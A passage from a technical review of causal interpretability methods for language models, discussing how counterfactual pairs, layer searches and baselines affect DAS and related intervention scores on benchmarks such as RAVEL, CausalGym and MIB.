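The carry-only pair, like every pair built the same way, cannot distinguish the carry from any of the other three quantities, because swapping the carry should produce exactly the counterfactual's own answer. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the middle-layer features probably represent the tens digit of the output, which is perfectly correlated with the carry on these pairs.

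Averaging over both halves of the data partly hides the problem. DAS scored 65% at its best layer on Llama, but features that held only the front part of the answer would average 53% without encoding the carry. They would pass every carry-only pair, as well as any random pair in which the tens digits of both sums add up to the same number, which happens about 7% of the time if all digits are equally likely. A swap with no effect would average about 25%, because the carry is the same on both sides of roughly half the random pairs.

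The failure on random pairs removes the evidence for a carry in the middle layers. It also counts against a carry that a 16-dimensional subspace can swap at the two token positions tested. Llama could still have a carry at another token or in a form that no linear subspace isolates, as Mueller and colleagues note. They also suggest that the model may have no carry variable and add some other way.

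*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later benchmark entry, a version of DAS that passes the features through a non-linear function during training. This version clearly improved on DAS for city attributes in Llama 3.1 8B, but its best score for the carry was again 65%. This result makes the non-linear explanation slightly less likely, though the entry tested only one simple function.

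It also helps to record what else a failed swap changes. In the search for a carry in written-out addition, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports the share of pairs on which all the other digits stayed the same. One checkpoint reached the predicted answer on 12.5% of pairs and kept the other digits the same on 90.3%, so most swaps failed without disturbing the rest of the sum. Another reached the predicted answer on 1.6% and kept the other digits the same on only 62.5%, so the swap often changed digits it should have left alone.

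### Why minimal pairs are a weak test

Swapping features between inputs that differ in only one variable cannot show whether those features isolate that variable. If two inputs differ only in the carry and its consequences, copying the entire activation vector gives the right output, so features can pass the test however much else they contain. A test of isolation therefore also needs differences that the swap should not transfer, like those used to train Davies and colleagues' masks.

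Minimal pairs are still common. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* scores its subspaces on 100 held-out minimal pairs. Swapping only a few directions offers some protection because it can't copy the whole vector, but we can't tell from the pairs what else those directions carry.

The same issue arises when researchers hold one variable fixed to study another. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), the researchers wanted one subspace for the category of an answer and another for the model's preferred answer within a category. To train the second, they paired prompts from the same category that had different answers. These pairs keep category changes out of the training signal, but they don't penalise the subspace for also carrying the category. The researchers did run the reverse check,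 swapping the category subspace between prompts of the same category and measuring whether the preferred answer changed.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, design their pairs to rule out specific alternative explanations. Their models are given an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and classify the claim as true, false or unknown. They hypothesize that the model first checks whether both sentences describe the same event, and answers "unknown" if they don't. If they do, it compares their polarity (whether each is affirmative or negated) and answers "true" if the polarities match and "false" otherwise.

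Suppose the base has two affirmative sentences about the same event, so its answer is "true". The table shows what the model should answer after a swap, depending on what the features encode.

| Negated in the counterfactual | Claim's polarity | Assumption's polarity | Whether the polarities match | The finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | False | True | False | False |
| Assumption only | True | False | False | False |
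| Both | False | False | True | True |

A study that negated only the claim could not distinguish the claim's polarity from the answer or from whether the claim and assumption match in polarity. With all three counterfactuals, the claim's polarity, the assumption's polarity and the match between them each predict a different pattern. However, the columns for the match and the answer are identical, so these pairs can't show which of the two a subspace represents.

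Separating the polarity match from the answer requires sentences about different events. If the counterfactual's claim is about PlaceB, its answer is "unknown", but its two polarities may still match. Doan and colleagues tested such cases separately and found that the subspace for the match transfers only under some combinations of matching and non-matching events. Their evidence that this subspace encodes the comparison itself is therefore weaker than their evidence for the two polarities. They also tested the polarities with base prompts about different events, where the answer must stay "unknown" even if the counterfactual's answer is "true" or "false".

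For each variable, they report the lowest IIA across the controls that identify it, because a high average can hide one failed contrast. At the last token of the claim, the lowest IIA for the claim's polarity was 88.1% in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini. For the assumption's polarity it was 70.2% and 68.3%. On the multiple-choice pairs, letter features would score 0% for position under this rule instead of 33%.

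### Changing a city's country but not its continent

*RAVEL* applies the same idea to facts about entities, such as a city's country, continent and language. By changing the question, a researcher can test whether the same swap changes the country and leaves the continent and language unchanged.

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has at least four attributes, chosen to be related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, and its time zone is a good clue to its country. Its latitude and longitude are less closely related, but a method could confuse them because both are numbers of the same kind.

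Let E be the entity in the base prompt and E′ the entity in the counterfactual. For features that supposedly hold attribute A, out of n attributes in total, *RAVEL* computes Cause, Iso and their average, Disentangle, as:

Cause(A) = share of questions about A that the model answers with the value for E′

Iso(A) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ (share of questions about A* that it still answers with the value for E)

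Disentangle(A) = ½ · [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

The sum runs over every other attribute A*. The overall score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle over its attributes.

A swap with no effect has an Iso of 100% and a Cause near 0%, which gives a Disentangle score of about 50%. A swap that copies everything also scores about 50% if the entities differ in every attribute, because Cause is then near 100% and Iso near 0%. A Disentangle score is therefore hard to interpret without its two components.

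Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, meaning that an intervention changes the target attribute. Its loss doesn't penalize changes to other attributes, so the subspace it learns for country can include any direction that helps change the country, even if that direction also changes the language. In Llama 2 7B, intervening on the subspace that ordinary DAS found for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time.

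Multi-task DAS adds the other questions to the loss:

L = L_cause(A) + (1/(n − 1)) · Σ L_iso(A*)

Both kinds of loss term are cross-entropies computed with the same subspace W. Suppose the prompt is about Paris and the counterfactual is about Tokyo. The training target is "Japan" if the prompt asks for the country, but it remains "French" if the prompt asks what language people speak there. A direction that changes both answers lowers the first term but raises the second, so the second term's gradient pushes W away from that direction.

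This raised the Disentangle score over ordinary DAS by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 points on new prompt templates. It separated language from continent well, but country and language remained entangled, as did latitude and longitude. *RAVEL* reports that all five supervised methods it tested had difficulty with these same pairs.

Such a failure could mean that the features are poorly chosen, that the network stores both attributes in the same directions, or that the causal model is wrong. *RAVEL*'s scores assume that the network looks up each attribute independently, but it might derive the language from the country. Changing the country would then also change the language, and a low Iso score would be the correct result. A researcher could test this with a second causal model in which language depends on country.

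### Balancing the pairs

If the output should change on a share p of the pairs, full-vector patching scores about p and doing nothing scores 1 − p. When nine in ten pairs require a change, full-vector patching could therefore reach 90% without isolating any variable. Mueller and colleagues set p to one half in their version of *RAVEL* by asking about the swapped attribute in half of the base prompts.

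Pairs whose answer should stay the same also differ in difficulty. Swapping Paris for Rome leaves the continent as Europe even if the features transfer everything about the city. Swapping Paris for Tokyo would change it to Asia in that case, so it is a much better test of isolation. If a researcher reports only the total number of unchanged answers, readers can't tell how many came from easy pairs.

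Counterfactuals that contain no question are useful for a similar reason. Half of Mueller and colleagues' counterfactuals for cities are ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. When the counterfactual is a question about Tokyo's continent, the model computes an answer, and a swap might copy that answer along with the city's attributes. A swap from a Wikipedia sentence is therefore less likely to give the expected output by coincidence. For the country variable in Gemma 2 2B, scores on these sentences were generally lower.

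Curated pairs may be less necessary for training than for testing. Muratore and Mathis compared training on a fixed list of pairs with training on random pairs of comparable prompts, and the random pairs recovered most of the performance. Random pairing gives each prompt many more possible partners and can produce combinations that the list doesn't contain. A test set still needs deliberately chosen pairs, because the combinations that distinguish two hypotheses may be rare.

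### Keeping only the examples a model gets right

Discarding examples that the model gets wrong keeps its mistakes from counting against the features, but it can remove many of the most informative pairs. Gemma 2 2B answers all the original multiple-choice test questions correctly, but only 70% of them when random letters replace the usual labels. Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model fails on any counterfactual they use, so at most 35 of the 50 public test questions can remain. Qwen 2.5 0.5B answers 52% correctly with random letters, which leaves at most 26. With 35 pairs, an IIA of 90% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

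The examples left after filtering are also not a random sample, because they include only questions the model answers correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answers 66.5% of the benchmark's city questions correctly and Gemma 2 2B answers 70.5%, and the cities they know are probably the more famous ones. A subspace that works on those cities is evidence about how the model recalls facts it knows. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to cover explanations of failures as well. Reports of an IIA score should include the number of pairs left after filtering for each kind of change.

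### Transfer to new entities and sentence types

Some held-out pairs differ from the training pairs more than others. On *RAVEL*, multi-task DAS scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompt templates. The new templates still ask about cities from the training data, so a search that has fitted those cities can still score fairly well. In early layers of Llama 2 7B, the features found for a city's country did not generalise to unseen cities.

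For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues use new names, places, objects and templates in each split. Doan and colleagues keep all prompts about one event in the same split, and a test event never appears in training, even as a distractor. Their subspaces, trained on sentences with "did not", also worked for other forms of negation and for some examples from MNLI, a collection of more varied sentence pairs.

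Testing transfer to new inputs helps identify a variable only if those inputs break the correlation in the training pairs. A search trained on carry-only pairs in one wording would probably also do well on carry-only pairs in another, since the front part of the answer would still change with the carry.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) tests whether a direction learned from some grammatical constructions also works on others. In "What did Mary buy?", the word "what" is the object of "buy" but stands at the start of the sentence. Linguists call the displaced word a filler and the place where it would normally stand a gap. The same relation appears in "The book, Mary bought", an example of topicalization. The paper trains one-dimensional DAS either on a single construction or on all constructions except one.

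*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that Pythia-6.9B's representations of seven constructions were partly shared, but transfer between them was uneven. It tended to run from frequent constructions, such as questions with "what", to rare ones, such as topicalization. Swaps also had stronger effects when both sentences involved animate things or both involved inanimate ones. This suggests that the learned direction, or the way later layers use it, is related to animacy. A test set in which every pair matched in animacy could not have revealed this.

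## Comparing layers and token positions

With a well-designed set of pairs, researchers can test whether a swap at one site isolates a variable. To locate the variable in the network, they repeat the test at many sites and compare the scores. The comparison is harder to interpret than any single score because sites differ in other ways besides whether they hold the variable.

### Making a layer profile

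A network may encode the same variable in different directions at different layers, so each site gets its own featurizer:

```
for each layer l:
    for each candidate token t:
        train a featurizer on the training pairs, swapping at (l, t)
        score[l, t] ← IIA on held-out pairs
```

Prompts differ in length, so a candidate token is defined by its role, such as "the last token of the city's name", rather than its position in the sequence. In most of their tasks, Mueller and colleagues tried both the last token of the prompt and a task-specific token, such as the letter of the correct option. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so trying two tokens at each layer takes 52 training runs for each combination of variable and method. They kept the better token at each layer, then reported the highest and mean scores across layers.

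Comparing only the highest scores can hide large differences between methods. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, every method tested on the answer's position, including full-vector patching, reached 99% or 100% at its best layer. Mean scores across layers ranged from 49% for full-vector patching to 78% for DAS. Presumably, at some layer the vector holds the position and little else that affects the answer, so any method does well there.

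The mean doesn't show how IIA varies across layers. A variable with an IIA of 100% in half of the layers and 0% in the others has the same mean as one with 50% in every layer. The mean also includes layers where the network has not yet computed the variable, so even a perfect method may not reach 100%. Keeping only the better token at each layer obscures any movement of the variable from one token to another. The full grid of layers and tokens avoids these problems, but it is harder to compare across models and each cell is noisy.

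Even when every layer and token position is tested, the results depend on the counterfactual pairs. For a city's country in Gemma 2 2B, DAS reached a high IIA in layers 18 and 19 when the counterfactual was a question about a city. When the counterfactual was a Wikipedia sentence, the clearest signal was at the last token of the city's name in the middle layers. The network may not need to move the country to the end of the prompt when the prompt isn't a question.

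### Answer position in Gemma 2 2B

The multiple-choice task has one of the clearest patterns across layers and token positions in the benchmark. DAS can swap the answer's position at the correct option's letter in the middle layers and at the final token in later layers. Its IIA averages 77% across layers, compared with 44% for full-vector patching.

In the salmon question, the correct option is the fourth in the base (D) and the third in the counterfactual (F). At the letter token, the swap takes position features from the vector at F and writes them into the vector at D. If the swap works, the model answers C, the third letter in the base question. Later layers therefore seem to read a position from the token where the swap happened and then look up the letter for that position, in the same order as the causal model, rather than just copying the letter at that token.

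The move to the final token fits this account. The network needs the position at that token to look up the letter, and changing the position after the lookup should no longer matter.

The profile doesn't show how Gemma finds the correct option. To swap at the correct letter, the researcher must already know which letter is correct, and the causal model treats this step as a lookup table. The grid also covers only two tokens, so it doesn't show whether the position is available elsewhere, for example at the text of the correct option.

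The results for the answer-letter variable are very different. Full-vector patching scores 100% at the last layer and last token by construction, but it averages only 61%, while DAS averages 95%. Mueller and colleagues say full-vector patching fails at other sites because the letter is mixed with information about order and position. DAS separates the letter from this information at almost every layer.

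A flat profile like this gives little information about location. The letters are part of the prompt, so the correct letter's token encodes its own identity from the start. In early layers, a swap at that token may work only because it has the same effect as editing the prompt.

### What a high score leaves open

As the addition example showed, a variable can score well at layers that only pass it on. In the multiple-choice profile, the value may also have come from another token. The score at the final token rises when attention copies the answer's position from the letter token, though the network had already computed that position.

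Swapping the output of a single component can narrow this down. In a typical transformer, the residual stream at one token grows by two additions per layer:

r(l) = r(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. If the feed-forward block in layer 8 computes a carry, swapping the relevant part of m(8) should change the answer, but swapping m(9) should not. If swapping a(8) changes the answer instead, the carry probably came from another token. The evidence that layer 8 computes the carry is stronger if earlier layers hold the carry's inputs, such as the two ones digits, in a form that swaps can also change.

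A gradual rise is ambiguous too. An IIA of 50% at layer 8 could mean that the network has finished computing the variable on half the prompts, or that it has written only part of the value on every prompt. Listing which pairs succeed at each layer helps distinguish these two cases. If the pairs that succeed at layer 8 also succeed at all later layers, and more pairs succeed as depth increases, the network probably finishes at different depths on different prompts.

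### Why a score may be low

The variable may be at a token nobody tested. The search for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B tested only two tokens, so its low scores apply only to those two.

The network may also store a variable at more than one token. Suppose two tokens each hold A = 1, and a later layer adds the copies and takes the sign of the sum. Swapping one copy to −1 gives a sum of 0, which matches neither value of A. A profile built by swapping one site at a time would therefore show low scores at both tokens, even though each holds A in a perfectly linear form. Swapping both copies in the same run avoids this problem, because the sum becomes −2 and its sign gives A = −1.

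The network can also stop using a copy. After the final token has picked up the answer's position, the vector at the letter may still contain it, and a probe would still find it there. Swapping that copy would not change the output because the network has already read it, so the low score is correct in this case.

Linear methods can fail because a layer encodes the concept non-linearly, and differences between layers can disappear under a more flexible map. Training can also fail, as in the equality experiment, where DAS scored below a search over neuron groups even though DAS could have found the same solution. Applying a subspace trained at one layer to the next layer, without further training, tests for this with little compute. If the subspace trained at layer 11 scores higher at layer 12 than the one trained there, training at layer 12 missed a better subspace.

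Depth also changes how much a feature affects the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured this effect for SAE features that each stand for a single word. The directions of these features lie close to the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Wherever such a feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text, they removed it from the residual stream and recorded the change in the model's score for the word. As a control, they removed random features of similar strength. They tested seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing the single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the controls.

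In Gemma 2 2B, removals in the first quarter of the layers lowered the score by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.26 for removals in the last quarter. The pattern was reversed for disruption to the layers between the removal and the output, where removals in the first quarter caused about seven times as much disruption as those in the last. The researchers measured this disruption with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the vectors at later layers. The rank correlation with depth was 0.70 for the effect on the output and −0.65 for the effect on later layers. Word identity would therefore seem to matter late if judged by the output, but early if judged by the later layers.

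Cho and colleagues conclude that early features affect what later layers compute, while late features act directly on the output. Part of this pattern may arise simply because the network has many layers left to restore the word after a change at layer 3, but almost none after a change at layer 25. Under either explanation, effect size is a poor guide to where a concept is. This problem affects IIA less because IIA tests for one predicted answer, but a weak swap in an early layer can still fade before it reaches the output.

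The researchers also measured compensation by checking, after each removal, whether the word kept roughly its old rank when read out at the same layer. It did for 62–71% of features in the Gemma 2 models with one family of SAEs, and for 96–98% in two Llama-based models with another family. Both the models and the SAEs differ, so this gap can't be attributed to either alone. But when the researchers tested two families of SAEs on the same model, Gemma 3 1B, the rates were 91% and 68%, so how replaceable a feature looks depends partly on the SAEs. These tests set features to zero and have no causal model, so they provide evidence about depth and redundancy but not about where a particular variable is represented.

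### Whether two layers use the same subspace

Equal scores at two layers don't show that the layers use the same directions. A network could store A along direction u at layer 5 and along a perpendicular direction v at layer 10, and featurizers trained separately at each layer would score 100% at both.

To test for a shared subspace, a researcher can train W at layer 5, freeze it, and use it for swaps at layer 10:

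h′ = h₁₀(b) + W₅·W₅ᵀ·(h₁₀(c) − h₁₀(b))

In this example the swap along u would leave A unchanged. If the IIA stays high instead, layer 10 still responds to the old directions. A stricter test takes the counterfactual's coordinates from layer 5 and writes them into the base at layer 10. This can succeed only if each value also has similar coordinates at both layers. Residual vectors tend to grow with depth, which alone may make the coordinates differ.

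It is also possible to compare the subspaces directly. If both have k dimensions, their overlap is

overlap = (1/k) · ‖W₅ᵀ·W₁₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. For the benchmark's 16-dimensional answer-position subspaces in Gemma 2 2B, that is 0.7%. For its 1,152-dimensional answer-letter subspaces it is 50%, so an overlap of one half would mean nothing.

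Cho and colleagues used a related measure on their SAEs. They took the 50 main directions of each layer's features and averaged the cosines of the angles between the subspaces of adjacent layers. In GPT-2 small, the average was 0.26 between the first two layers and above 0.9 between later ones. Random 50-dimensional subspaces in its 768-dimensional space would give about 0.22, so the first two layers overlap hardly more than chance. In Gemma 2 2B, where chance is about 0.13, the average started at 0.23 and reached only about 0.5 in later layers. The measure describes whole dictionaries, and training each layer's SAE separately adds some differences. Even so, the low averages in Gemma are a reason not to assume that a subspace found at one layer will work at the next.

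Low overlap is weaker evidence of a difference than failed transfer. If the learned subspaces include directions that the network ignores, two runs at the same layer can produce subspaces that overlap little but work equally well. Comparing two seeds at one layer gives a baseline for how much difference to expect.

### The cost of picking the best site

With 50 test items and a true IIA of 90%, the standard error is 4.2 points. Someone who scores 26 layers and reports the highest score will tend to pick a layer that scored above its true IIA by chance. The table gives the expected highest score when every site has a true IIA of 90% and the errors are independent.

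| Sites compared | Highest score, 50 items | Highest score, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 91% |
| 26 | 97% | 92% |
| 52 | 98% | 92% |

The real bias is usually smaller because researchers score all layers on the same items, so the errors tend to go in the same direction, and only the few highest-scoring layers are likely to be selected. But on a small test set, selection alone can easily produce a gap of three or four points between the best layers of two methods. Mueller and colleagues describe choosing the token and layer by the same score they report, so their best-layer figures on the small multiple-choice set probably include some of this bias.

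Choosing the site on validation data and reporting its score on separate test data fixes this problem, as it does for k. The benchmark enforces this separation for outside entries by scoring them on a private test set only after entrants submit their featurizers and token positions.

A separate test set removes the bias from the score, but the choice of layer remains uncertain. If one layer has a true IIA of 90% and another 86%, the worse layer will score higher on 50 validation items about one time in four. A report is more accurate if it names every layer that the data can't distinguish from the best. Since all layers are tested on the same items, two layers can be compared by counting the items on which one succeeds and the other fails. If they disagree on eight items and split them five to three, there is no reason to prefer either.

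Running several random seeds adds another way to select a high score by chance. If a researcher keeps the best of three runs at each of 26 layers and then picks the best layer, the result is the maximum of 78 scores. Plotting every run is better because it also shows layers where the method works only sometimes. For example, scores of 95%, 94% and 55% come from a good layer with one failed run, but their average of 81% makes the layer look only moderately good. If only one run can be kept, the researcher should choose it on the validation data too.

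### Three explanations at different depths

A study from June 2026 shows how much a score from a layer search can change under a more specific test. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* examines short texts that end with a missing pronoun. In one, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they", the second refers to a customer as "she", and the third leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. The correct answer is "they". The researchers compared three causal models:

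- Group binding retrieves the pronoun that the text gave the technician ("they").
- Recency repeats the latest pronoun ("she").
- Stereotype uses the pronoun that the model associates with the job ("he").

They ran Boundless DAS at every second layer of six models and kept the layer with the highest IIA on the evaluation data. The prompts in this search were mixed, so two explanations could both score well by predicting the same pronoun. They then retrained at the chosen layers on three sets of 14,400 examples. In each set, two of the explanations predict the same pronoun for the counterfactual input, which is meant to isolate the third. The table gives each explanation's IIA in the layer search, then its IIA on the set meant to isolate it.

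| Model | Group binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% → 75% | 74% → 58% | 78% → 80% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 78% → 79% | 60% → 38% | 78% → 89% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94% → 75% | 67% → 69% | 64% → 84% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 62% → 76% | 76% → 89% | 72% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% → 52% | 90% → 60% | 100% → 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 93% | 84% → 95% | 76% → 87% |

Gemma had the highest search score and the largest drop in all three columns. A perfect IIA in the search did not establish that layer 10 holds a bound pair of occupation and pronoun.

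The best layer often differed between explanations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was layer 14 for group binding and recency and layer 7 for stereotype. The researchers treat this as a first, only suggestive sign of separate subspaces. For OLMo 2 7B, the paper lists layers 14, 14 and 16 in one table and layers 8, 6 and 0 in another, so the layers it reports for that model are unreliable.

The researchers also froze each learned rotation and tested it on all three sets. In Gemma, the recency rotation scored 99% on the set that isolates recency, and 12% and 0% on the other two. The rotations for group binding and stereotype tended to do well and badly on the same sets. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* concludes that these two behave as one overlapping subspace, but the scores show only that they pass and fail similar tests. In Qwen the two rotations are seven layers apart, and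 the paper doesn't compare their directions. Training both at the same layer and measuring their overlap would test the conclusion more directly.

Finally, the researchers combined the three explanations in a weighted model of the pronoun probabilities after a swap. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the fit was between 0.915 and 0.995 across ten models. But group binding alone reached at least 0.86 in nine of the ten, so a high value is weak evidence that a model uses all three. These swaps exchanged whole vectors at the chosen layers, so the fit doesn't test the learned subspaces.

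### Learning where to intervene

Testing every token separately becomes expensive, and a short list of candidates may miss the right one. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose the tokens. It still works within one layer that the researcher picks. Its inputs are a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both prompts. It scores every pairing of a base token with a counterfactual token, along with the option of leaving a base token alone. It also produces a vector v that reflects a learned subspace into a new one:

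H = I − 2·v·vᵀ / (vᵀ·v)

I is the identity matrix. H is orthogonal, so the directions stay at right angles to each other as the subspace changes with the description. During training, a base token can receive a blend of several counterfactual tokens, but at test time the method pairs each token with at most one other.

On *RAVEL* with Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS had an average Disentangle score of 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS at the last token of the entity's name. Both figures come from the best layer between 10 and 15. The score rose from 77% to 96% for verbs but stayed at about 75% for Nobel laureates. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much compute for one attribute. It selected more than one token in 53% of cases.

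HyperDAS consistently read from the city's name in the counterfactual prompt, but the tokens it wrote to in the base prompt changed with depth. At layer 7 it often wrote to the word "is" after the city's name, at layer 15 mostly to the name itself, and at layer 29 often to punctuation in prompts written in JSON, a data format that uses many braces and quotation marks. Sun and colleagues note that such tokens were not previously known to store attributes. The result shows only that writing to these tokens changes the answer as required, and the network may not normally store the city's country there.

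Even within a single name, HyperDAS tended to read from and write to different tokens. For cities with three-token names, it read from the last token in at least 95% of counterfactual prompts but most often wrote to the second-to-last. If a token holds the concept, it should work for both reading and writing. A variant trained to treat the prompt it reads from and the prompt it writes to alike most often used the last token for both, and it scored slightly higher on cities (84% against 82%). But its average over all entity types was only 76.9%, mainly because its score on verbs fell to 63%.

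Sun and colleagues worry that a method as flexible as HyperDAS could add information to the model instead of finding what is there, and they found that it used one shortcut. If the base prompt asks for Vienna's country and the description asks for the latitude subspace, the correct answer after the swap is still Austria. HyperDAS learned to make no swap when the question and the description didn't match, which produces the correct answer without separating latitude from country. The researchers now hide the part of the base prompt that reveals the question.

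Blending tokens hid another failure. With either no penalty on multiple pairings or too strong a penalty, HyperDAS scored about 94% on occupations when it could blend tokens, but both versions failed when each token had to pair with a single other token.

Even with these safeguards, HyperDAS has more freedom than ordinary DAS, which uses one subspace for every pair. HyperDAS can select different tokens and a different subspace for each pair, based on the target model's activations in every layer. Without access to these activations, its score on cities fell from 82.4% to 76.1%. The access might help it find the right site, or it might let the second network perform some of the computation itself. To separate these explanations, a researcher could fix one token rule and one subspace for each concept, then measure IIA on new pairs with ordinary swaps.

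## Baselines, controls and benchmark results

A high IIA can have several causes other than a well-chosen subspace. Researchers test for these by running simpler methods on the same pairs at the same site, and each comparison below addresses a different cause.

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| No swap | The score comes from pairs whose answer should stay the same |
| Full-vector patching | Selecting features adds nothing |
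| Random subspace of the same size k | Any k directions would do |
| Mask over neurons | The new coordinates add nothing |
| Mask over principal components | Directions of large variation would do |
| Probe or mean-difference direction | Training through interventions adds nothing |
| Shuffled or arbitrary targets | The featurizer learned the task itself |

Full-vector patching needs no training, so it makes sense to run it first. If it scores as well as DAS, the site may still hold the variable, but there is no evidence that DAS separated the variable from other information at that site. The comparison is uninformative on minimal pairs, where copying the whole vector can score 100%.

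How demanding a random subspace is depends on k. Suppose a variable A lies along one direction and is +1 on the base and −1 on the counterfactual. Swapping k random directions out of d moves A, on average, to

1 − 2k/d

In Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, this is 0.99 for k = 16, 0.75 for k = 288, and 0 for k = 1,152, the benchmark's setting for the answer letter. A random subspace of 1,152 dimensions moves A halfway to its new value, which may be enough to change some answers.

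If a mask over neurons does as well as DAS, the rotation was unnecessary. If it does worse but a mask over principal components matches DAS, a rotation helped but didn't have to be learned through interventions. Both comparisons are easier to interpret when the methods swap similar numbers of dimensions, which an unpenalised mask doesn't guarantee.

A researcher can also use a probe's direction or a mean difference in the same swap formula as a DAS direction. If the DAS direction does better, it may be the variable's true direction, which the labels alone didn't reveal. It may also be some other direction that produces the right words, which DAS could find because it is trained using the model's output.

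Training on wrong targets helps separate these two possibilities. If every pair gets a random target, a search can succeed only by memorising pairs, and its score should fall to chance on new ones. But a search can also learn a consistent but arbitrary rule, such as "dog" whenever the counterfactual has a singular subject and "give" whenever it has a plural one. There is no reason to expect the network to follow this rule, yet the search can apply it to new sentences, so held-out pairs would not reveal the problem.

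### CausalGym and the effect of a control

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) runs several of these comparisons on English grammar. It has 29 tasks, 28 of them from SyntaxGym, a collection of tests that psycholinguists use on language models. In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the counterfactual is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, so *CausalGym* turns the items into templates and generates 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs for each task.

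They tested nine models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At every layer and several token positions, seven methods each proposed one direction, and the researchers swapped the coordinate along it. They measured how far the swap moved the odds from the base's word y_b to the counterfactual's word y_c:

score = log [ p(y_b | b)/p(y_c | b) · p′(y_c | b)/p′(y_b | b) ]

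Here p is the model's normal probability and p′ is its probability after the swap. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect. The overall score is the average across layers of the score at each layer's best token position.

For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give" but kept the same division of sentences into two classes. They subtracted the control score from the original score at each site and called the result selectivity. Each cell in the table gives the original score, then the selectivity.

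| Model size | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | PCA | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 → 1.84 | 1.16 → 1.38 | 1.04 → 1.24 | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| 160M | 7.93 → 2.93 | 3.13 → 3.27 | 2.23 → 2.34 | 1.26 → 1.24 | 0.02 → 0.04 |
| 1B | 10.74 → 3.34 | 3.66 → 4.24 | 3.17 → 3.09 | 2.07 → 1.78 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 → 2.48 | 3.42 → 3.79 | 2.91 → 2.85 | 1.81 → 1.50 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

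Before the subtraction, DAS scores by far the highest at every size. In the 6.9B model it scores 9.95, which means that a typical swap multiplies the odds of the counterfactual's word by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe. After the subtraction, DAS leads only in the three smallest models, and by just 0.01 in the third. The probe leads from 160M upwards, and the mean difference also beats DAS from 1.4B upwards. The share of the DAS score that the subtraction removes rises from about half in the smallest model to three quarters in the largest.

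Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. That is a fair reading of the drop, but the new ranking doesn't show that probes find better directions. A probe learns to tell two classes apart, and the control keeps those classes, so the probe learns the same direction in both tasks. DAS is retrained on the new words, so the control penalises only DAS for its ability to adapt.

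DAS also has to use real information to pass the control. The output words are arbitrary, but to produce "give" for plural subjects, DAS must still read from the counterfactual whether the subject is plural. A more informative test would train a direction on "is" and "are" and check, without retraining, whether it also switches "was" and "were". A direction that only raises the score of one particular word would probably fail this test.

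Some of the probe's lead is an artefact of how the researchers computed selectivity. In the 6.9B model, the probe's selectivity is higher than its original score, which is possible only if the control scores are negative at some sites. At those sites, the swap happened to move "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction, and taking the best token position at each layer favours such chance results. The effect is too small to explain the gap between 3.79 and 2.48.

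Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), one of the seven methods, had almost no effect. It scored 0.27 in the 6.9B model, close to the score for a random direction. LDA finds the direction that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each. Arora and colleagues don't explain the low score, but a two-dimensional example suggests a reason. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on the first coordinate and 0.2 on the second, with within-class variances of 1 and 0.01. LDA gives the second coordinate more weight because it is much less noisy, and its direction is proportional to (1, 20). This direction classifies well, but a swap along it moves the first coordinate by only about 0.01, so nearly all of the difference between the classes remains.

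The disagreement over ranking matters less for locating a concept, because DAS and probes mostly agreed on which tokens had the largest effect at each layer in the 1B model. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the opening "No" makes "any" a possible next word, while "The" calls for "some". Swaps show this signal moving to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers and to "landed" in later ones. Arora and colleagues repeated the DAS search on earlier training checkpoints and found that "landed" mattered from step 1,000, "has" from step 2,000 and "that" from step 3,000.

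All of these tests swap one direction between minimal pairs and score a swap higher for changing the output. None checks whether the swap also changes other variables.

### Five methods on MIB

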